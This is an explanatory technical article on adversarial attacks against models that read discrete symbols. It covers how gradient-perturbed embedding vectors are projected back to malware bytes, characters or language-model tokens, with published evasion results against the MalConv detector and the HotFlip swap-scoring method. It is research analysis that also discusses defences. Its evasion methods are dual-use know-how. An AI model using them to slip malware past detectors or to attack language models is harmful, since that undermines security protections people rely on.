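# Projecting continuous perturbations onto discrete inputs: malware bytes, text characters and language-model tokens

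## From symbols to vectors and back

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns images, where an attacker can calculate how to nudge each pixel and apply the change directly. Other models take strings of symbols. Some malware detectors read a program file byte by byte, some text classifiers read characters, and language models read tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. Neural networks compute with real numbers, so the first layer of such a model converts each symbol to a vector, which is a list of real numbers. An attacker who knows the model can calculate how to change these vectors to make an error more likely. But a virus scanner accepts files and a chatbot accepts text, so the attacker must then convert the changed vectors back into symbols, which can undo much of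 that gain.

### Why a symbol's number is of no use

A computer stores every symbol as a number. A byte is a whole number from 0 to 255, and a token's number is its position in the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens the model can read. These numbers are only labels, so their sums and averages mean nothing. In a text file, the adjacent byte values 116 and 117 stand for the letters t and u. In the machine code of an ordinary PC, they can stand for the opposite instructions "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal".

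*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) presents MalConv, a neural network that detects malware from the raw bytes of a file. Raff and colleagues did not feed in the byte values as numbers, because that would imply that some bytes are intrinsically closer to each other than others, whereas the meaning of a byte depends on its context. They also rejected an older technique that treats a file as a greyscale picture with one pixel per byte. Rescaling such a picture blends bytes into intermediate values, which presumes that byte values are numerically meaningful, an assumption they call "objectively false".

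A one-hot vector avoids making unrelated bytes look close. It has 256 entries, one for each possible byte, with a 1 in the chosen byte's position and 0 everywhere else. Any two different one-hot vectors differ in exactly two entries, so every pair is the same distance apart, √2. But the vectors consist almost entirely of zeros, and their equal spacing hides any real similarity between bytes, as Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples on Discrete Sequences for Beating Whole-Binary Malware Detection*.

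### The embedding table

The usual remedy is an embedding table, a matrix *M* with one row for each symbol. With *N* symbols and vectors of *D* numbers, the table has *N* rows and *D* columns. To embed the symbol *a*, the network copies out row *a*, written *m*ₐ below. Multiplying the table by the one-hot vector *e*ₐ has the same effect, because the single 1 picks out a single row:

*m*ₐ = *M*ᵀ*e*ₐ

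Training sets the numbers in the table, usually along with all the other parameters of the network, so symbols that occur in similar contexts can end up with similar rows. Kreuk and colleagues write the whole network as two functions, one after the other:

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*))

Here *x* is the string of symbols, *h* looks up the row for each symbol, and *g* is everything that happens afterwards.

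Attacks and training both use a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. For a detector that outputs the probability that a file is malicious, a common choice is −log *f*(*x*) when the file is malicious and −log(1 − *f*(*x*)) when it is harmless. A malicious file that scores 0.9 then has a loss of about 0.11, and one that scores 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. The gradient of the loss is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each number that may vary, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Training applies these steps to the model's parameters, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and applies them to the input, using a loss that falls as the model gets closer to the desired mistake. For malware, the attacker can use −log(1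 − *f*(*x*)), which falls as the detector gives the file a lower probability of being malicious.

Those steps work on the vectors but not on the symbols. The function *g* accepts any vectors of the right length, including ones that are not in the table, and it has a gradient at almost every point. A derivative measures the effect of an arbitrarily small change, whereas a byte can change from 116 to 117 but not to any value in between. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes MalConv as not differentiable from end to end, since its first layer is a lookup table, and takes the gradient with respect to the embedded byte instead.

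### A gradient for one-hot vectors

There is still a way to get one number per symbol out of the gradient. It starts by pretending that the one-hot vector *e* may hold any real numbers, so that the vector passed to the rest of the network is *z* = *M*ᵀ*e*. Let *v* be the gradient of the loss with respect to *z*. A small change *d* in *e* changes *z* by *M*ᵀ*d*, and so changes the loss by about *v* · (*M*ᵀ*d*), which equals (*Mv*) · *d*. The gradient with respect to the one-hot vector is therefore

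∇ₑ*L* = *Mv*

or in words, the table multiplied by the gradient for the embedding. Its entry for symbol *b* is the dot product *m*_b · *v*. For a detector with 256 bytes and 8-number vectors, a single multiplication turns the 8 numbers of *v* into 256 numbers, one for each byte that could stand in that position.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses this gradient to attack text classifiers. It represents replacing character *a* with character *b* as a vector with −1 in the position for *a* and +1 in the position for *b*. The estimated change in the loss is then the gradient's entry for *b* minus its entry for *a*, or (*m*_b − *m*ₐ) · *v*. This is only an estimate, because the gradient describes tiny changes and a replacement jumps from one row to another. Following the gradient in small steps does not help either because, as Kreuk and colleagues note, a one-hot vector that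 has moved slightly is no longer one-hot and so represents no byte.

This invented example uses a table with four symbols and two dimensions. The input is the symbol A, and the attacker's loss is (*z*₁ − 1)² + (*z*₂ − 1)², the squared distance from the point (1, 1). At A, the loss is 2 and the gradient *v* is (−2, −2).

| Symbol | Row of the table | Entry of *Mv* | Actual loss with this symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
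| A | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| B | (2, 0.5) | −5 | 1.25 |
| C | (0, 3) | −6 | 5 |
| D | (−1, −1) | 4 | 8 |

The gradient estimate makes C the best replacement, with a predicted fall of 6 in the loss. Replacing A with C actually overshoots the low point and raises the loss to 5. B is the only symbol that lowers the loss.

### Projection and the projection gap

An attacker who can move the vector freely can reach a lower loss than any of the four symbols gives. Gradient descent takes *z* to (1, 1), where the loss is 0. This is an embedding-space perturbation, a change to the vectors that the network reads. The changed vectors need not correspond to any symbols, and (1, 1) does not. If the attacker replaces it with the symbol whose row is nearest, which is B, the loss rises to 1.25.

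Projection is this replacement of a perturbed vector by a symbol. Choosing the nearest row is the simplest method, and there are others. The projection gap is the attacker's loss after projection minus the loss before it:

projection gap = *L*(after projection) − *L*(before projection)

In the example it is 1.25. The original input had a loss of 2. The attack on the vector reduced the loss to 0, and the loss for the version an attacker could actually submit was 0.75 lower than the original, a reduction of a little over a third.

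A preimage is an input that produces a given vector exactly. The symbol B is the preimage of (2, 0.5), and the point (1, 1) has none. We can also look for preimages of a language model's hidden states, the vectors that its later layers compute. Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states, so a state that came from a prompt has only one preimage. Finding it efficiently is still hard, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) addresses that problem. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that if a vector is added to a model's hidden states, almost surely no prompt produces the altered states exactly. Prompts produce only a countable set of points in a continuous space, so nearly all points in that space have no preimage.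 Some prompt might still have a similar effect without matching the altered state exactly.

### Why images are easier

Image files also hold whole numbers. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier in almost the same form as the byte detector. The first step rescales whole-number pixels, from 0 to 255, to real numbers between 0 and 1, and a neural network then classifies the result. An attacker who has adjusted the real numbers must round each pixel to one of 256 levels, which is also a projection.

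The difference is that pixel levels have a meaningful order. Level 117 is slightly brighter than level 116, and rounding moves a pixel by at most half a level, about 0.2 per cent of the full range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observe that images with 8 bits per pixel discard differences below 1/255 of the range anyway. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore ignored the whole-number requirement while they optimised an image, and rounded at the end. The rounding slightly weakened their attacks. When they needed to restore the strength, they changed one pixel value at a time, and this never failed.

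Rounding is harmless only when it is small relative to the perturbation. An attack that changes pixels by a tenth of the range moves them about 25 levels, so a rounding error of half a level rarely matters. Carlini and Wagner sought much smaller changes, and they warn that the effect of rounding on these "cannot be ignored". Bu and colleagues later measured the effect on 20 open-source tools for making adversarial images. Fourteen were less successful after the images were rounded to whole numbers, eight of them by more than 50 per cent, and in the worst cases success fell from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. A projection gap can therefore occur with images too, but an attacker can often shrink it by allowing a slightly larger perturbation, since the next pixel level is always close. The rows of an embedding table are not evenly spaced in this way, and the nearest row to a perturbed vector may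 be far away or belong to a symbol with a quite different effect.

### Three settings and their sizes

MalConv has a small table but reads inputs of up to about two million bytes. As Kolosnjaji and colleagues describe it, each byte becomes a vector of 8 numbers, so the table has 256 rows and 8 columns. Two convolutional layers then scan the vectors for patterns. Raff and colleagues gave the network 128 filters, each covering 500 bytes and moving 500 bytes at a time, which makes about 4,000 separate windows in a file of two million bytes. One layer's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and gate the other's by multiplying them. Max pooling keeps only each filter's strongest response in the file, and fully connected layers turn these responses into a probability. The file counts as malware if the probability is at least 0.5.

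Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character classifier that sorts news stories into four subjects: world, sport, business, and science and technology. Its symbols are the characters of an ordinary alphabet, each represented by a vector of 25 numbers.

Language models have embedding tables with far more rows and columns. GPT-2 (2019) has 50,257 tokens and Llama 2 (2023) has 32,000. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) lists the vocabulary sizes of newer models, most of which have 100,000 tokens or more; Qwen3.5-4B has 248,320. The paper's figures count the rows of each model's output matrix, which has one row per token like the embedding table, and they include some reserved or unused rows.

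| Model | Symbols | Numbers per vector | Numbers in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 256 bytes | 8 | 2,048 |
| News classifier | characters of an alphabet | 25 | 25 per character |
| gpt-oss-20b | 201,088 tokens | 2,880 | 579 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 129,280 tokens | 7,168 | 927 million |
| Llama 4 Scout | 202,048 tokens | 5,120 | 1.03 billion |

Even with only 256 symbols, an attacker cannot try every combination. Ten bytes allow about 10²⁴ combinations, and ten gpt-oss-20b tokens allow about 10⁵³. Attackers therefore accept the extra work of converting symbols to vectors and back, because a gradient gives them a direction in which to search.

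### Who can submit vectors

Security researchers had terms for this difficulty before language models became its best-known case. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs, PDFs and texts, from the feature space, which contains the numbers that a classifier computes on. A feature mapping converts objects into features. Converting features back into objects is the inverse feature-mapping problem, and in many settings the mapping is neither invertible nor differentiable. An embedding table is a fairly mild case. As long as no two rows are equal, each row corresponds to exactly one symbol, and the difficulty is with vectors that match no row. The symbols must also form a usable object, such as a program that still runs.

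A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that their white-box gradient method succeeded more often than a black-box attack that tries random character changes and observes how the classifier responds.

An attacker's knowledge of a model does not determine which inputs the attacker can submit. Someone with a full copy of a malware detector has white-box access and can optimise vectors on that copy, but the detector on a victim's computer still reads a file. Similarly, someone can study an open-weight language model (one whose parameters are public) before attacking a company's chatbot built on it, but the chatbot takes text. Anyone who runs the open-weight model on their own machine can pass it any vectors directly and needs no projection.

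vLLM is a widely used program for running language models. Its documentation page *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains that a model "is not limited to processing only the embeddings corresponding to its token vocabulary". A vLLM server can accept vectors over a network in place of text, but only if its operator switches the option on. vLLM advises operators to do so only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server.

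## Rounding perturbed vectors to the nearest byte

In 2018 two groups of researchers independently published ways to turn adjusted vectors back into the bytes of a file. Both added bytes to a malicious program where they do not affect how it runs, and used MalConv's gradient to choose their values. One group converted the vectors back to bytes after every step, while the other rounded them only once, at the end.

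### The byte closest to a line

Kolosnjaji and colleagues give the added bytes random values and then improve them one at a time. Suppose the current byte is *a*, so that its vector *z* is the row *m*ₐ, and let *v* be the gradient of the malware score *f* with respect to *z*. The score falls fastest in the direction

*n* = −*v* / ‖*v*‖

where ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*, so *n* has length 1. The attack draws a straight line through *z* in this direction. If the gradient stayed the same along the whole line, the score would keep falling as the vector moved forward. The table's rows rarely lie on the line, so for each of the 256 bytes *b* the attack computes two distances:

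*s*_b = *n* · (*m*_b − *z*)

*r*_b = ‖*m*_b − *z* − *s*_b *n*‖

The value *s*_b is how far forward along the line the row lies, and it is negative for rows behind *z*. The value *r*_b is the row's distance from the line. The attack discards every byte whose *s*_b is zero or negative, then picks the remaining byte with the smallest *r*_b. After the last added byte, it returns to the first added byte, and it stops when the score falls below 0.5 or after a fixed number of passes.

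The gradient estimate of the change in score from replacing *a* with *b* is (*m*_b − *m*ₐ) · *v*, which equals −‖*v*‖*s*_b, so the forward condition *s*_b > 0 holds exactly when the gradient predicts a fall in the score. The rule uses only the sign of this estimate, not its size, so it may select a byte that is barely forward of *z*, or one so far forward that the gradient at *z* no longer describes the score there.

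In the following invented table, the current byte is P and the descent direction is (1, 0).

| Byte | Row of the table | Forward distance *s* | Distance from the line *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (current) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Q | (1, 0.8) | 1 | 0.8 |
| R | (6, 0.2) | 6 | 0.2 |
| S | (−0.5, 0) | −0.5 | 0 |

The line rule selects R, since S lies behind the starting point and Q is further from the line than R is. The result of rounding to the nearest row depends on how far the vector has moved. The nearest row is P up to a distance of 0.82, Q from 0.82 to 3.44, and R beyond that.

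Kolosnjaji and colleagues trained a version of MalConv on half of a collection of 9,195 malicious and 4,000 harmless files. It detected about 85 per cent of the malware in the other half. They attacked 200 malicious files and repeated the whole procedure for three different splits of the collection. Adding 10,000 bytes, about 1 per cent of the million that the detector reads, let 60 per cent of the files escape detection. Adding random bytes had little effect. In one file that they examined closely, the successful attack repeatedly used a small group of byte values.

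They point out that evasion may have been easier because their collection was small and their input was half as long as the original MalConv's. But they added the bytes at the end of the file, where MalConv's gradient is much smaller than at the beginning, so the same number of bytes nearer the start could have had more effect.

### Free movement, then the nearest row

Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, move all the added vectors at once. This is the second version of their paper, and the first, *Adversarial Examples on Discrete Sequences*, has the fuller account of the rounding. Their loss *L* is low when the detector calls the file harmless, and they tried two kinds of step:

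*z* ← *z* − *ε*∇*L*  (the L2 step)

*z* ← *z* − *ε* sign(∇*L*)  (the max-norm step)

*ε* sets the step size, and the sign function turns each entry of the gradient into 1, −1 or 0. (The first version has plus signs, which would raise the loss, and the second corrects them.) The attack repeats the step until the detector classifies the vectors as harmless, and only then replaces each vector with the byte whose row is nearest.

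In the first version, Kreuk and colleagues attacked 100 files. After rounding, all 100 passed as harmless with max-norm steps, with an average confidence of 0.99, and 88 passed with L2 steps, with an average confidence of 0.86. They attribute the 12 failures to rounding, because the vectors had moved so far that they no longer resembled any row. Their algorithm supports at least the claim that rounding caused the failures. It rounds only after the vectors have fooled the detector, so any file that reached the rounding stage and then failed must have failed because of rounding.

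The L2 failures might also have come from vectors that moved too little. A max-norm step changes each of a vector's 8 numbers by *ε* wherever the gradient is not exactly zero, so the vector moves by about 2.8*ε* even if its gradient is tiny. An L2 step moves the vector in proportion to its gradient, which leaves some vectors almost where they started. A vector that has moved less than half the distance from its original row to the nearest other row always rounds back to its original byte. The paper does not report how far the vectors moved, so it is unclear which of the two explanations is right.

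The second version reports success rates of 99.21 per cent for L2 steps and 98.83 per cent for max-norm steps, with 500 to 999 added bytes. A later passage on adding more bytes gives nearly the same figures but swaps the two kinds of step. Adding up to 2,500 bytes made almost no difference, whereas Kolosnjaji and colleagues' attack succeeded more often with more bytes. The two papers used different files and separately trained detectors, so the gap between 60 and 99 per cent does not show that rounding at the end is better.

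### A penalty that pulls towards the middle of the table

Kreuk and colleagues' remedy for the failures, in the first version, was to penalise vectors for straying from the table. They add a second term to the loss:

*L*\* = *αL* + (1 − *α*) Σᵢ minⱼ *d*(*z*ᵢ, *m*ⱼ)

Here *i* runs over the positions in the file and *j* over the 256 bytes, *d* is a distance, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. The minimum picks out the nearest row for each vector, so this term is zero when every vector is exactly on a row. That would be a sensible penalty. But the authors note that the minimum is not differentiable, and they replace it with the sum over all the bytes:

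Σᵢ Σⱼ *d*(*z*ᵢ, *m*ⱼ)

They justify using the sum of distances because it is an upper bound on the smallest distance. This is true, since distances are never negative. But lowering the sum does not necessarily lower the smallest distance, and here the two reach their minima at different points.

The paper does not specify *d*, so take the squared distance first. Let *N* be the number of rows and *m̄* their mean. Write *z* − *m*ⱼ as (*z* − *m̄*) + (*m̄* − *m*ⱼ) and expand the square. The cross terms cancel, since the deviations of the rows from their mean add up to zero, which leaves

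Σⱼ ‖*z* − *m*ⱼ‖² = *N*‖*z* − *m̄*‖² + Σⱼ ‖*m*ⱼ − *m̄*‖²

The last term does not depend on *z*, so the gradient of the penalty is 2*N*(*z* − *m̄*). Gradient descent on the penalty therefore moves every vector towards the mean of the table, which is generally not a row, regardless of which byte is nearest.

In a made-up example, three bytes have one-number vectors at 0, 1 and 8. The original penalty would pull a vector at 1.2 toward the nearest byte, at 1. The replacement penalty, the sum of squared distances to all three bytes, is 47.72 at 1.2 and 50 at 1, and its minimum is 38 at the bytes' mean, 3. It therefore pushes the vector away from the byte at 1 and toward 3, which is two units from the nearest byte.

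Using ordinary distance instead of squared distance does not solve the problem. The sum of the distances to a set of points is convex, so it has only one low region. Its lowest point is the geometric median, a kind of central point of the table, which may coincide with a row but is the same for every vector.

The replacement was also unnecessary. The minimum lacks a gradient only at exceptional points, such as those equally far from two rows, and everywhere else its gradient is that of the distance to the nearest row. MalConv's own max pooling is a function of the same type, and gradient descent copes with it. Anyone who wants a smooth penalty can use

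−*τ* log Σⱼ exp(−*d*(*z*, *m*ⱼ)/*τ*)

which is never more than *τ* log *N* below the true minimum, and so approaches it as the positive number *τ* shrinks.

The paper also describes *α* inconsistently. In the equation, *α* multiplies the classification loss, so *α* = 0 leaves only the distance penalty. According to the text, *α* = 0 leaves only the classification loss, and this setting is the baseline, with success rates of 88 and 100 per cent. The experiments must have followed the text, because an attack that used only the distance penalty would have no information about the detector.

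With L2 steps, the best result was 95 per cent, at *α* = 0.5, where both readings give the two terms equal weight, so the result does not depend on which reading is right. But the improvement is only seven files out of 100, and this *α* was the best of several values tried. If the improvement is real, the most likely reason is that a pull towards the middle stops vectors from drifting far outside the table, not that it brings them close to a byte. With max-norm steps, success was already 100 per cent without the penalty. The second version no longer describes the penalty, but its algorithm still contains the undefined symbol *L*\*, so readers cannot tell whether the later success rates relied on the penalty.

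### Projecting during or after optimisation

In *Adversarial EXEmples*, Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020) fit these attacks and several others into one framework, RAMEN. A RAMEN attack alters the file, computes its features, improves the features with the gradient, and then searches for an allowed alteration that brings the file's features as close as possible to the improved ones. For a byte detector, the features are the embedding vectors and the last step is projection. They classify Kolosnjaji and colleagues' projection as "closest positive (iterative)" and Kreuk and colleagues' as "closest (non-iterative)".

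Both attacks take repeated gradient steps, but they compute the gradients at different points. The iterative attack computes each new gradient at a real byte, so the gradient reflects the last replacement and can help correct a bad one. In the non-iterative attack, all the gradients after the first come from points that usually match no bytes, and the effect of the real bytes is unknown until the attack has finished.

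An attack that projects at every step needs a rule that can select a byte other than the current one. Demetrio and colleagues give an example with two bytes, whose vectors are (1, 2) and (1, 5). A gradient step moves the first byte's vector to (1, 4.5), which rounds to the second byte. If the step had ended short of (1, 3.5), rounding would have restored the first byte, and an attack that rounded after every such step would never change the byte. Two methods avoid this problem: the line rule, whose choice of byte doesn't depend on the step's length, and free movement, which lets many small steps accumulate before rounding.

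The line rule takes a lot of computation because it needs a new gradient for every byte it changes. Kolosnjaji and colleagues allowed up to 20 passes over 10,000 bytes, or 200,000 gradient computations for one file, whereas a free step moves all the vectors with a single gradient.

When Demetrio and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on 104 malware samples, the attack that rounded at the end had little effect on most of their detectors. They attributed this partly to late projection, since an attack that succeeds on the vectors can fail once they are rounded to bytes. But their experiment does not isolate that cause. Some of the detectors read only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so bytes added at the end of a longer file never reached the network. The attack based on the line rule also did poorly against those detectors.

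### An attempt to reproduce the attacks

In *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) tested both ideas on MalConv models trained on sets of very different sizes. The smallest, Mini, had 8,598 files and was meant to resemble Kolosnjaji and colleagues' collection. The public EMBER set had 900,000 files, and the Full set had 12.5 million. For each model, they picked 400 malicious files that it classified correctly.

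None of the files altered with the line rule escaped detection. Suciu and colleagues note that their MalConv fills the unused end of its input with a special padding symbol, whereas Kolosnjaji and colleagues used the byte value 0 in the original set-up. They also tracked individual bytes during the attack and saw some cycle repeatedly through the same sequence of values. This can happen because the rule forces a byte to change at every visit if any row lies ahead of it.

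Demetrio and colleagues later found the line rule quite effective against MalConv, with about 10 kilobytes of added data. Their model also had a separate padding symbol, so that symbol alone cannot explain the earlier failure. Two other differences might explain it. Demetrio and colleagues' version changes only a limited number of bytes in each round, so it avoids replacing the rest needlessly. They also set the detection threshold so that only 0.1 per cent of harmless files would raise a false alarm. For MalConv, this meant that a file escaped detection if it scored just below 0.99, a far easier target than the 0.5 that Kolosnjaji and colleagues had to reach.

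Suciu and colleagues had more success with a one-step version of Kreuk and colleagues' attack. It adds random bytes, computes one gradient, moves each added byte's vector by one max-norm step and rounds it to the nearest row. The table gives the share of files that escaped detection.

| Added bytes | Mini | EMBER | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 13% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 26% | 52% |
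| 10,000 | 1% | 33% | 71% |

Random bytes never worked, however many were used. So a single gradient and a crude projection keep enough information to fool a well-trained MalConv in most cases, even though the step discards almost everything about the gradient except its signs. If each vector has 8 numbers and the gradient has no zero entries, a vector can reach only 2⁸ = 256 points from a given starting byte. Suciu and colleagues add that the choice of distance measure for the rounding did not greatly affect this attack.

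MalConv's max pooling helps explain why such a crude method works. It keeps only each filter's strongest response, so the added bytes can hide signs of malice elsewhere in the file by producing stronger responses that replace the original ones. Kreuk and colleagues found that the strongest responses in their own detector moved to the added bytes. When they copied the bytes made for one file into others, 75 per cent of those files still passed as harmless.

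Surprisingly, the model with the most training data in the table was the easiest to fool. Suciu and colleagues suggest that more data teaches a model more about sequences of bytes, which makes a single gradient more informative. They think the Mini model had memorised its small training set, so its gradient was a poor guide to changing many bytes at once. The Mini model was indeed weak, with an accuracy of 73 per cent against 89 per cent for the Full model. But there was only one model per training set, and the EMBER model came ready-made with the data, so something other than the amount of data may have contributed.

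A further experiment altered unused bytes already in the files, but kept the original byte if the new vector was more than a set distance from the original vector. At best, 15 per cent of files evaded the EMBER model, with 14 per cent of the available bytes changed, and 28 per cent evaded the Full model, with 58 per cent changed. The EMBER model's gradients at these positions were very small.

### Rounding features that are 0 or 1

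Some malware detectors never see the bytes. They work from a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether an Android app requests a certain permission, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A gradient attack turns these into fractions, and rounding then has only two values to choose from. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, compared three ways to do it, on apps with 10,000 features each:

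- Threshold rounding turns values of 0.5 and above into 1 and the rest into 0.
- Randomised rounding treats the fraction as a probability, so 0.7 becomes 1 in 70 per cent of cases.
- Prioritised rounding, their own method, starts again from the original features and sorts the proposed changes by size. It makes the largest change in full, runs the detector, and goes on to the next until the detector calls the app harmless.

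They applied these methods to the output of two attacks. *σ*-zero is designed to change as few features as possible. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the L2 size of the whole change, which tends to produce small changes across many features. The four detectors were an ordinary neural network and three networks with defences against such attacks. The table compares the success of prioritised rounding with that of the better of the two older methods.

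| Detector | *σ*-zero, prioritised | *σ*-zero, next best | Carlini–Wagner, prioritised | Carlini–Wagner, next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 94.88% | 100% | 49.45% |
| AT-rFGSM | 85.95% | 78.64% | 68.36% | 26.10% |
| AT-MaxMA | 92.56% | 81.31% | 65.37% | 37.18% |
| PAD-SMA | 79.64% | 69.91% | 36.82% | 8.25% |

Rounding distorts an attack only slightly when its changes are concentrated in a few features, but greatly when they are spread across many. If an attack raises 20 features from 0 to 0.3, threshold rounding returns all 20 to 0 and removes the attack entirely. Randomised rounding sets about six of them to 1, chosen by chance. Prioritised rounding sets them to 1 one at a time, querying the detector after each change, for as long as necessary. This makes it as much a search as a rounding rule, and the final change can be much larger than the one the gradient attack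 produced.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi then built prioritised rounding into a new attack, *σ*-binary. During the optimisation, the attack rounds a copy of the features and saves the copy if it evades the detector with fewer changes than the best so far. The next gradient step continues from the unrounded values, so the attack can test rounded candidates throughout without losing the small movements that rounding would erase.

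The new attack beat PAD-SMA, the strongest of the defences, in 94.56 per cent of cases when it could change any number of features. In earlier tests, 15 gradient attacks had succeeded in less than 16.55 per cent of cases. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attribute such underestimates to crude rounding and to attacks not tuned to the defence being tested. A large projection gap can therefore make a detector look robust when the attack was just bad at converting perturbed vectors into valid inputs. Their results are for lists of features, however, so an attacker would still have to build a working app with those features.

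### Byte-level detectors since then

Researchers are still developing detectors that read raw bytes. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) present one based on the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and report 98.35 per cent accuracy. Projection from vectors to bytes is also still used, partly for defence. *RoMA* (2025) describes a program that identifies which hacking group wrote a piece of malware. During training, the method takes one gradient step on the vectors, converts the result back to bytes, and trains the network on the altered files.

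According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), training on altered files works well against the early byte-level attacks, including Kreuk and colleagues'. The paper also describes newer attacks that target the program's control flow, the order in which its instructions can run.

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same files and attacked them without gradients. A genetic algorithm generated altered files, scored them with the detector, and combined the most successful alterations, using at most 500 queries per attack. The robustness score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and summarises how many altered files the detector still caught as the changes grew larger.

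| Detector | What it reads | Accuracy on unaltered files (F1 score) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | features designed by experts | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDNN | bytes, as vectors of 10 numbers | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | bytes, as vectors of 8 numbers | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv | bytes, through an embedding table | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18 | the file as a greyscale picture | 0.97 | 0.01 |

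MalConv was among the most accurate detectors but did badly under attack, even though the attacker never computed a vector and so had nothing to project. The difficulty of projection therefore does not protect against an attacker who searches among real files. The embedding table also does not by itself determine how robust a detector is, since BBDNN has one and did almost as well as the expert features, while the picture-based detector has none and came last. However, BBDNN reads only the first 102,400 bytes of a file, so some of the alterations may not have reached its input.

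An attacker can also avoid projection by testing every byte value. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) notes that one can try all 256 values at a given position in the file and keep the one that gives the lowest malware score. This needs no gradient and introduces no rounding error, but a single pass over 10,000 bytes would take about 2.6 million runs of the detector.

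A compromise that needs less computation uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement bytes, then runs the model on some of the resulting files. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested this on Magika, a network that Gmail uses to identify an attachment's file type and send it to the right malware scanner. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90 per cent of cases. They then developed a defence with Google's engineers, who have since deployed it in Gmail. Against the defended model, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded in only 20 per cent of cases.

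## Scoring symbol swaps by the gradient

HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack on text classifiers, uses the gradient to score every possible replacement of one symbol by another, then makes the replacement with the best score. Every candidate is a real symbol, so there is no perturbed vector to round. But the score can be badly wrong for a symbol whose embedding is far from the current symbol's.

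### One score for every swap

The score is the estimate already given for the change in the loss, where *v* is the gradient at the current vector. It is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a flat slope around that vector:

score(*a* → *b*) = (*m*_b − *m*ₐ) · *v*

An attacker who wants a low loss picks the swap with the lowest score. Ebrahimi and colleagues want to raise the classifier's loss on the correct label, so they pick the highest.

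Within one position, *m*ₐ · *v* is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect their order. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) leaves it out because its attack picks a position at random before comparing tokens. An attack that also chooses the position needs the full difference, since a swap gains little where the current symbol already suits the attacker. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the full difference for defence. It edits a language model's written reasoning so that another model trained on the text learns less from it, and each edit is the best-scoring swap across all positions and tokens.

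Scoring swaps by the gradient is fast. One forward pass computes the loss and one backward pass computes the gradient at every position, which is enough to score every swap. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible single-character swaps, and measuring their effects exactly would take 13,800 forward passes.

### Insertions, deletions and sequences of changes

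HotFlip treats an insertion as a chain of replacements. The news classifier stores each word in a fixed number of slots and fills the unused ones with padding. Turning "cat" into "cart" changes the third slot from t to r and the fourth from padding to t. A deletion shifts the later letters one slot to the left.

A chain of *N* replacements changes *N* entries of the one-hot vectors by −1 and *N* entries by 1, so the change has length √(2*N*). HotFlip divides the sum of the replacements' scores by this length. An insertion that involves four replacements therefore needs twice the total score of a single replacement to rank equally with it. The correction does not depend on distances in the embedding table, since every single replacement has length √2.

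To make several changes, a greedy attack takes the best-scoring one, computes a new gradient and repeats. Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly used beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at once, in their case ten. At each step, the attack computes a gradient for each of the ten texts, scores the possible next changes, and keeps the ten sequences with the highest totals. For three changes *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃, the total is

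∂*J*(*x*₀)/∂*c*₁ + ∂*J*(*x*₁)/∂*c*₂ + ∂*J*(*x*₂)/∂*c*₃

where *J* is the classifier's loss, *x*₀ is the original text, *x*₁ is the text after the first change and *x*₂ is the text after the second. Each gradient comes from the text as altered so far, so a later score reflects the earlier changes. The total still relies on estimates for changes that the attack has already made. Using the measured loss for those would cost nothing extra, because the forward pass computes it anyway.

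With a beam of ten and 20 changes, the search takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. Measuring all 13,800 replacements for each text in the beam would take about 2.8 million forward passes.

Some useful changes work only in combination. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives the example of a double negative, which a greedy search that makes one change at a time would miss. Beam search can find such a pair only if the first change scores well enough on its own to stay in the beam.

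### Three rules applied to four symbols

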